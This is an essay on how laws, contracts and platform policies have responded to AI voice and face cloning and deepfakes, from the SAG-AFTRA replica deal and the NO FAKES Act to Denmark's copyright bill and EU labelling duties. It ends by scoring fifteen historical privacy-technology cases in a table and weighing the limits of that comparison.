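Software that copies a voice or a face has far more legitimate uses than software that undresses people in photographs. In 2024 the country singer Randy Travis, who had lost most of his speech after a stroke, released a song in an AI version of his old voice. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose neurological disease had made her hard to understand, used an AI copy of her voice to address the House of Representatives. Legislators have therefore mostly allowed these tools to be sold and regulated their use. Some rules require the consent of the person copied, and others require a label so that the audience knows what it is seeing or hearing.

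### How actors got a consent rule

Film-makers copied actors' faces before they had AI. Crispin Glover played the hero's father in *Back to the Future* (1985) but could not agree terms for the sequel. The film-makers hired another actor, fitted him with prosthetics made from a mould of Glover's face, and mixed his scenes with old footage of Glover. Glover sued in 1990 and settled, reportedly for $760,000, so no court decided whether a studio may copy a face in this way, and the case set no precedent for other actors.

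American actors won a general rule on digital replicas in 2023, after their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days, partly over this issue. The union said that studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans forever, which the studios denied. The agreement that ended the strike required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to give a reasonably specific description of how they would use it. If the actor took part in making the replica, for example by sitting for a scan, the studio also had to pay for the days of work that the replica saved. If the studio built the replica from old footage, it negotiated a price with the actor. Replicas built from old footage did not require consent if free-speech law protected the use, as in satire or a docudrama.

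Actors could enforce the norm behind this contract, that one should ask before copying a person, although it was no stronger among them than elsewhere. They could all stop work at once, and the big studios bargained through a single association, whose signature covered most of the major employers. Studios and actors also expected to work together again, and the union could pursue a breach for someone too worried about future work to complain. The studios also gained, because the contract set out how they could use replicas lawfully.

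About 78% of the members who voted approved the deal. Some opponents feared that consent would become a condition of being hired, and the agreement did not stop a studio from choosing a more willing actor. It also bound only the companies that signed it. Video-game performers had to strike separately for nearly a year to win AI protections from game companies. No union contract could have bound whoever made "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated the voices of the pop stars Drake and The Weeknd and got hundreds of thousands of listeners before streaming platforms removed it.

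### Making a voice into property

Legislators have tried to give everyone a right enforceable against strangers, as Warren and Brandeis proposed in 1890. Tennessee, home of much of the American music industry, passed the ELVIS Act in March 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the act lets recording artists sue over the commercial use of their voices and exempts news, comment and criticism, among other uses.

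The Act also allows lawsuits against suppliers of tools, so part of it resembles a capability ban. It applies to software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of a "particular, identifiable individual" without permission (quoted in Manatt's *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals' Voices*). That seems to cover a model trained to sing like one star. Whether it covers a general program that can copy any voice from a short sample is less clear, because such a program isn't made to copy a particular person. The 1968 ban on bugging equipment uses a similar test and has a similar weakness.

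A proposed federal law, the NO FAKES Act, would give every American a property right in their voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the May 2026 version as the fourth in about three years. People and companies would be liable for distributing an unauthorised replica, and platforms for knowingly hosting one. The sponsors' statement, Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), lists the big record companies, SAG-AFTRA, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. The technology companies may like that it would override future state laws on replicas, sparing them from following dozens of different rules.

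The sponsors also mention a school athletic director in Baltimore whom police arrested for using AI to fake a recording of his principal making racist remarks. Police could evidently act without the new law, but it would give the principal a legal claim of his own, including against a platform that knowingly kept the recording online.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the bill. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argued that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. The 2026 version partly addresses this objection by letting people contest a removal, but the procedure is demanding. Someone whose parody has been removed must supply a notarised signature, an address, a telephone number and an email address, and accept the jurisdiction of the federal courts. The platform sends a copy to the person who complained, and may restore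 the parody after at least 14 days unless the person who complained sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the grounds for restoring it risks having to pay $25,000 or more. An anonymous satirist would have to give their name to the person they mocked, and two weeks can be too long to wait during an election campaign. Platforms will probably take down most of what people report, as X did with copyright complaints in the University of Michigan team's experiment.

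The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September Senator Blackburn asked the whole Senate to pass it without a formal vote, which any single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried about satire from sites like The Onion and about the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

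### Denmark's slow start

Denmark has chosen copyright law for the same purpose. In June 2025, its government and several other parties agreed to protect the general public against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, and performers against imitations of their performances. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), publishing an imitation would require the consent of the person imitated, and the protection would last for 50 years after that person's death. Germany's 1907 statute on portraits requires relatives' consent for ten years after a person's death.

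Copyright law is an unusual way to protect a person's face, but once national law makes an imitation illegal, people can report it under the Digital Services Act. The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Moderators would therefore have to decide whether a video is mainly satire and, if so, whether it is dangerous misinformation, which even courts find difficult.

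The first draft of the Danish bill, published on the website of the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, set a starting date of 31 March 2026. By June the planned date was 1 July, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) from IP Helpdesk, an EU advice service. The government did not introduce the bill until October, as Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes that it will take effect at the turn of the year. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) adds that somebody had turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* (2026) describes a similar right that Cyprus adopted before Denmark, in March 2026, but there is no evidence yet from either country of how such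 a right works in practice.

### Sora's changing defaults

A company can change its rules much faster than a parliament can. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, and an app for sharing the results. Living people had to opt in by recording themselves and choosing who could use their likeness, while historical figures were available to everyone. At first, owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out if they didn't want them used.

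The defaults for the dead and for copyrighted characters quickly caused trouble. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and the actor Robin Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners more control. On 16 October the company paused videos of King at his estate's request, and said representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to exclude them. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness had also appeared in videos, despite the opt-in rule. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and two talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

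OpenAI could move this quickly because it controlled both the generator and the app, as xAI did with Grok. But the people who obtained the changes had estates, agents or a union to speak for them, and dead people who were not famous had no one to do this. The opt-in rule for the living was the strongest part of the design, but the security company Reality Defender said it got past the identity check within a day by using public footage of well-known people.

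It is unknown what the revised rules would have achieved over several years. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI closed it because it used too much computing power, so the closure is not evidence that consent rules make such an app unworkable.

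### Cloned voices and fraud

Consent rules do not stop fraudsters. In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, according to the firm's insurer. Early in 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video conference in which all the other participants were deepfakes.

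Such cases are well documented, but totals are not. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission that they lost $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024. That figure includes scams by text message, email and callers who used no cloning, and it excludes victims who never complained, so it doesn't show how much cloned voices added. Starling Bank, a British online bank, reported in 2024 that 28% of adults in its survey thought a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. Few people can tell a clone from a good mimic on a bad line, so the survey measures suspected scams.

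American regulators applied an existing law on automated calls to cloned voices. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so automated calls that use one generally need the recipient's prior consent. The commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its callers more carefully. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in 2025.

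The action against the telephone company probably matters more than the fine, because there are far fewer carriers than callers. The ruling does less to stop a fraudster abroad who calls grandmothers one at a time, or who leaves the message through an app instead of a telephone carrier.

Suppliers of cloning software could also help prevent copying without consent. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against it. Users of those four only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration, much like visitors to undressing sites. OpenAI was more cautious in March 2024, when it announced a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample but withheld it from general release.

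Families can protect themselves more directly by agreeing on a secret word, as the FBI advised in December 2024. A parent who hears a child's voice begging for ransom money can then ask for the word. This works however good the fakes become, because the parent no longer has to judge the voice. A secret word is free and easy to abandon, but a frightened person has to remember it. Nobody appears to have measured how many families have one or how often it stops a theft.

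Banks face the same choice on a larger scale, because some let customers identify themselves by voice. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. OpenAI recommended in 2024 that banks phase out the practice, but in July 2025 Altman told a conference at the Federal Reserve that some institutions were still accepting voiceprints. Ending the practice is the easiest adaptation available, since banks can ask for another form of identification and customers lose only a little convenience.

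### California's election laws

A rule against political fakes can suppress legitimate speech if it is too broad. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, published a mock campaign advertisement in which a copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on the subject.

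AB 2839 forbade people to distribute, with malice, materially deceptive images, video or audio of a candidate in the 120 days before an election if the content was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. The law allowed satire if it carried a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deceptive election content and label other such content.

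Kohls sued at once. On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839, which he called "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He noted that the required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. For the time being, he left in place a requirement to disclose manipulation in audio-only messages, which a few spoken words could satisfy. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, holding that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

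The judge objected that the law punished falsehoods about politicians without requiring proof of the kind of damage that libel or fraud law recognises, and that it exposed satirists to lawsuits from almost anyone who saw their work. He did not say that states must ignore election fakes. Lodge's 1912 bill against fake photographs gave satirists even less protection, because it made no exception for jokes.

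The need for a broad rule was also doubtful. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for resilience in AI policy, examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when candidates translated their speeches. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Their cases came from a journalists' list of known examples, which may omit fakes that circulated in private messages. A fake released a day or two before a close vote remains a danger because there is little time to correct it, but the 120-day ban covered much more than that.

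### Who marks the fakes

The European Union relies on disclosure for most fakes that are not sexual. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that supply generators must label the output with marks that software can detect, and people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, though a later amendment reportedly gave suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, the creator need only disclose the manipulation in a way that does not spoil the work. This avoids the fault Judge Mendez found in California's oversized label.

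France's criminal code forbids people to publish an AI-generated imitation of a person's image or words without that person's consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, where a label would not help the victim.

China regulates more of the process, from generating content to sharing it. Since 1 September 2025, its rules have required AI generation services to add both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The rules also forbid removing the labels or supplying tools to do so. A service may give a user an unlabelled copy if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record. This exception is sensible for film editors, but anyone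 willing to lie can also use it to get an unlabelled copy.

Western platforms have promised to label AI content voluntarily, but two tests found that they often failed to do so before the European duty applied. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, a tamper-evident record of how it was made. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. In the same month Indicator, the publication that later tested the undressing sites, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had labelled about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had placed on them. Google and Meta sometimes failed to label content from their own generators.

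Coverage this low can make labels misleading. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 clips are AI-generated, and that platforms label 30% of those and no genuine ones:

AI clips among the unlabelled = 70 / 970 ≈ 7.2%

A viewer who sees no label learns very little, since the chance that the clip is fake falls only from 10% to about 7%. A viewer who assumes that unlabelled clips are genuine is worse off than before labelling. If 95% of fake clips were labelled, the chance would fall to about 0.6%, and a missing label would be useful evidence. It would still be weak evidence for clips made by people who deliberately remove the marks. Programs that removed Sora's visible watermark appeared within days of its launch.

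Platforms have less incentive to comply than generators. A company such as OpenAI can easily add a mark to every file, but a platform has to preserve the mark when it compresses the video and then show a notice that may put viewers off. The audits found most failures at the platforms, to which the European duty to mark output does not directly apply. Repeating Indicator's test in 2027 with the same five platforms and kinds of post would show whether the law has improved labeling.

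## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

American actors won a consent rule by striking against studios that would want to hire them again. A woman whose photograph someone runs through an undressing site has no such leverage. Contrasts like this suggest that the six conditions matter, but scoring all the cases in the same way is a stricter test, because a pair of cases can be chosen to fit a theory.

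### How the scoring works

The table below has fifteen cases in which people recorded someone, or altered a picture or recording, and others responded with manners, a rule or a ban. It omits Google Street View and Italy's month-long suspension of ChatGPT, because those disputes were mostly about houses and training data. The first six columns score the six conditions, which describe the tool and its setting, not the response. A plus means that the condition usually holds, but three conditions have more exact rules. Visibility gets a plus if people can tell, at the time or soon afterwards, that someone has used the tool. Reversibility gets a plus if a typical victim can recover, or if a court or editor can undo most of the damage. A chokepoint gets a plus only if the authorities can find and penalise most of the suppliers or users.

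The last four columns rate each response by whether harm fell or stayed small, whether most legitimate uses survived, whether people who misused or profited from the tool carried most of the burden, and whether the arrangement still stands. A plus means yes, a minus means no, and a question mark means that the evidence is missing or the response is too recent to judge.

| Case and response | Visible | Repeat contact | Reversible | Separable | Choke-point | Shared benefit | Harm | Uses | Burden | Lasted |
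|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots, from 1888: manners | + | − | + | − | − | + | ? | + | − | + |
| Hand-made fake nudes, from 1888: obscenity law | − | − | − | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| Faces in advertisements, 1903: use rule | + | − | + | + | + | − | ? | + | + | + |
| Hidden microphones, 1968: capability ban | − | + | − | + | − | − | ? | + | + | + |
| Cameras in Florida's courts, 1979: judges' control | + | − | + | + | + | − | ? | + | + | + |
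| Lie detectors at work, 1988: ban on most employers' tests | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | + | + | + |
| News photographs, 1990: professional code | − | + | + | + | + | + | ? | + | + | + |
| Voice recorders in Illinois, 1994: consent for every conversation | − | + | + | + | − | + | ? | − | − | − |
| Camera phones in Saudi Arabia: sales ban | − | − | − | + | − | + | − | − | − | − |
| Camera phones in South Korea, 2004: shutter sound | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | + |
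| Google Glass, 2013: mockery and house rules | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| Actors' replicas, 2023: consent contract | + | + | + | + | + | + | ? | + | + | ? |
| Meta's glasses, 2026: warning light and place rules | − | − | − | − | + | − | ? | + | − | ? |
| Undressing by Grok, 2026: company limits | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | ? |
| Undressing sites, 2026: EU ban | − | + | − | + | − | − | ? | ? | ? | ? |

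The lie-detector law is the only case with four pluses for outcome, and the Saudi sales ban is the only one with four minuses. A plus for durability does not necessarily mean that a law worked well, since obscenity law has lasted more than a century while doing little for the women in the composites.

The clearest pattern is that in all five cases with both reversible harm and a chokepoint, the burden fell mainly on people who misused the tool or profited from it. Among the nine other cases with a known result, that happened only with the ban on hidden microphones. Separability does little to distinguish the cases, because twelve of the fifteen have it.

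### Two scores that could go the other way

Snapshots get a plus for visibility because the Kodak was a visible box that clicked. But the usual complaint was that strangers took pictures unnoticed. If the score should be a minus, the oldest example of successful etiquette involved a device that people often failed to notice, which would count against the prediction that manners restrain conspicuous devices better than hidden ones.

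Undressing sites get a minus for the chokepoint because their operators hide behind foreign registrations. This gives them the same scores as hidden microphones on all six conditions, and legislators responded to both with a capability ban. The closest precedent for the EU ban is therefore the hidden-microphone ban, which survived for decades but whose effect on the abuse is unknown. However, a few infrastructure companies serve most of the undressing sites. If those companies count as a chokepoint, the minus becomes a plus and the EU ban has no precedent in the table, because none of the older capability bans there had a chokepoint.

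### Matched pairs

Comparing two cases is most useful when they differ in only one condition. Open snapshots and hidden microphones are the obvious pair for testing visibility, but they differ in every condition except the chokepoint. People mostly relied on manners to deal with snapshots, and Congress banned hidden microphones. This fits the theory, but visibility may not be the reason.

Google Glass failed, while Meta's glasses sell in the millions. Of the six conditions, the two products differ only in visibility. This comparison is better evidence, though they also differed in price and fashion.

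Retouched news photographs and hand-made fake nudes differ both in repeat contact and in whether the harm can be undone. The photographer Allan Detrich had to face his editors and colleagues, and a newspaper can print a correction. Le Grange Brown sold his composites to strangers in saloons, and no correction would have made them forget what they had seen. AI undressing tools help to separate the two conditions. The abuse continues even when the user knows the woman, so repeat contact is not enough by itself to prevent it.

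Another pair of cases, faces in advertisements and undressing by Grok, differs only in reversibility and offers some support for that condition. An advertiser could withdraw a portrait and pay for having used it, and New York's rule against such advertisements has lasted more than a century. Women whom Grok undressed in pictures in December could still find such pictures on X in late March. But giving advertisements a plus for reversibility is generous, since Abigail Roberson took to her bed and never received any money.

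Employers' lie detectors and undressing sites differ in the chokepoint, since authorities can easily find employers but not the sites' operators. But they also differ in visibility, repeat contact and reversibility, so comparing them can't isolate the chokepoint's effect. The camera phone cases in Saudi Arabia and South Korea differ only in the chokepoint, and the Korean rule outlasted the Saudi one by at least 19 years. However, Saudi Arabia also had authorised distributors. The Korean rule required little of buyers, while the Saudi ban required them to give up the phone altogether. Whether a group of suppliers works as a chokepoint may therefore depend on what the rule requires of buyers.

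Causal conclusions from pairs like these rest on assumptions that rarely hold. Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* that inferring causes from a few matched cases requires assuming that there are no measurement errors, that only one cause is at work, that causes do not interact, and that a cause always produces its effect. The snapshot score alone violates the first assumption. Gisselquist adds in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that writers on the method tend to assume that researchers pick their cases systematically from a known population, but there is no complete list of devices that have threatened privacy.

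### Fifteen cases and 64 combinations

Each condition is either present or absent, so six of them can combine in 64 ways:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64

The 15 cases fill only 12 of these combinations, because the cases on advertisements, court cameras and lie detectors share one combination, and those on hidden microphones and undressing sites share another. The other 52 combinations, 81% of the total, are empty. Comparing a ban with a milder response in every combination would take at least 128 cases. Only the combination that includes lie detectors allows such a comparison now, and the use rule, the judges' control and the near-ban all did well there.

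Social scientists analyse this kind of table with qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which compares cases as combinations of conditions. *QCA for Field Research* (2025) recommends it for studies of 10 to 50 cases, so fifteen is within range. The difficulty is deciding what to assume about combinations that no case has. *Limited diversity and QCA solution types* (Glaesser 2022) discusses an invented example. Six countries with strong unions and strong left-wing parties have generous welfare states, while eight with strong unions alone and five with neither do not. No country has strong left-wing parties without strong unions, so the data cannot show whether such parties are enough to produce a generous welfare state or whether strong unions are also needed.

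The pattern in the burden column has the same gap. All five cases with reversible harm and a chokepoint were also separable, so we can't tell from them whether a rule would have been as fair if legislators had struggled to describe the harmful use. The table is fully consistent with both a simple law that has those two conditions and a narrower one that adds separability as a third.

Whoever assigns the scores also knows how each case ended, and may find a chokepoint wherever a ban held. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) similarly scores six pollution problems, such as leaded petrol, on three conditions for phasing them out: a cheap substitute, credible enforcement, and costs that fall on few producers. Three problems met all the conditions, two met none and one met them in part, so the cases cannot show which condition matters. It acknowledges that a set of cases scored by one person cannot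 test the idea, and proposes using at least thirty cases and several independent scorers.

### Dropping the lie detectors

The table's only evidence that a chokepoint makes prohibition work is the lie detector ban. It is the only prohibition marked as reducing harm, and it also prevented few legitimate uses, burdened the right people and lasted. The other three are a microphone ban whose effect nobody measured, a Saudi ban that collapsed, and an EU ban that took effect on 2 December. None of them has a chokepoint.

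A strict reader can get the same result without dropping anything. The 1988 Act barred most private employers from using the machine but did not ban the machine itself, so under the usual definition it is a very broad use rule.

The finding about the burden holds if the lie detectors are excluded. Among the remaining cases, the burden fell on the right people in all four with both reversible harm and a chokepoint, and in one of the nine without both. The finding also holds if any other single case is removed, although without the microphones the pattern would look suspiciously perfect.

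### Silent victims and American records

Nine of the fifteen cases have a question mark for harm, but only one has a question mark for legitimate uses. Shopkeepers, photographers and broadcasters complain publicly when a rule hurts them, while victims of secret recording often do not know about it or have good reason to keep quiet. A comparison based on surviving records will therefore tend to favour adaptation, because the losses from bans are easier to find than the harm people suffered while norms were developing.

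Official counts can also mislead about a law's effect. Suppose that 1,000 people a year are victims of some abuse and 5% report it. A new law halves the abuse and encourages 20% of victims to come forward:

before: 5% of 1,000 = 50 reports

after: 20% of 500 = 100 reports

Reports of the abuse have doubled although the abuse itself has halved. Critics could cite the rise in reports to call the law a failure, as could campaigners who want a harsher one.

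Eleven of the fifteen cases are mainly American. The First Amendment limits how far American legislators can restrict publication, and American courts have struck down several laws that went further. A country with a rule like Germany's 1907 statute on portraits might have had a different history with snapshots or fake nudes, but the table includes no German equivalent of those cases. Most of the evidence is also in English, which favours countries where journalists and litigants write in English.

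### Lists of panics and lists of restraint

The choice of cases can determine a study's conclusions. In *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, Geddes (1990) re-examined three respected studies in comparative politics that used cases selected for their outcomes. When Geddes tested the same arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed every time.

Failed bans and foolish warnings make good anecdotes, so people often collect them. The journalist Jason Feifer, who made a podcast from the Pessimists Archive collection, concluded that technological fear-mongering has a weak record (Feifer (2018), in the *Washington Post*). Pessimists Archive lists supporters who back it in the name of "encouraging and defending technological progress". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it,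 then regulate it. Its examples are novels, comic books, radio and video games, which all turned out to be tolerable, so they cannot show how often fear is mistaken. An online appeal for better data, *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, makes this objection and names nuclear weapons as a technology that people had good reason to fear. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) objects that optimists use such histories to shut down a needed debate about new ideas.

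Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that memory is biased the other way about restraint, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases, though he says that many need much more analysis. Some will probably turn out to be technologies that were too expensive or did not work well, so forgoing them took little restraint.

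The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, is a clearer example of the same problem. It searches for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology out of concern for others. Such a search can show that restraint is possible and how it happened, but not how often people try it and fail.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He concluded that norms are strongest when they support enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would lose its standing among doctors as well as its licence. He also doubted that the temptation to pursue these technologies was as strong as it looked, because a firm that built a reactor or sped up a vaccine could not have kept most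 of the benefit.

Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, stresses in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people can hold back without a treaty. One of her examples is human cloning, which scientists in different countries barely pursue although those countries have no explicit agreement against it. Stigma is much of the reason. But scientists need laboratories, funding and the good opinion of colleagues, so they have both repeat contact and a chokepoint, whereas a boy with an undressing app needs only a phone, and his friends may admire the result.

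### Analogies, and tools that people can copy

Legislators who cannot wait for 128 cases will reason by analogy. In LawAI's *AI is Like…*, Maas surveyed 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a pollutant, and warned that choosing one hides the others. An AI tool that undresses people in photos resembles a photographer's retouching kit, which suggests relying on professional standards. It also resembles a hidden microphone, which suggests a ban. A third comparison is to an obscene picture, but treating pictures as obscenity led Comstock's generation to ignore whose face was in them. LawAI reports a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures.

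A poor analogy can do lasting damage once legislators write it into a definition. Maas calls this "governance misspecification". In the 1990s the United States set export limits for "high-performance computers" as though ordinary computers would not get faster.

An analogy can be useful even when it fails. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics object to the comparison because AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

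The most serious obstacle to applying the table to software is that files spread more easily than devices. Someone has to manufacture each camera phone, lie detector or pair of glasses, and a smuggler has to carry it, while a program can spread at almost no cost. The United States had largely dropped its export controls on encryption software by 2000, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares those controls with the problem of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it very hard to stop people from using a model once its parameters are public. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* concludes more generally that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread.

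Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, fears that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they notice, as dangerous models are released, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names one close precedent for international control of a type of software. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. Export rules can restrain companies that sell such programs abroad, but do little about copies people already have.

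Of the fifteen cases, only undressing sites centre on software that users can copy and run at home, and the ban on those sites is a few days old. Stalkerware poses a similar problem for the microphone ban, and prosecutors have convicted very few sellers.

There is some evidence that lawmakers blame the technology too readily. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 incidents involving AI and asked what could have stopped each one. In 506 of them the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or compel its use, and in 126 someone would have had to build the means first:

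506 / (506 + 126) ≈ 80%

Thus, in four-fifths of the incidents that could have been stopped but were not, no one had the legal authority to stop them. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, which no institution had the power to review and withdraw. But a court's software has an owner and a known user, and legal authority is much less useful against a copy on a private laptop that the police do not know about.
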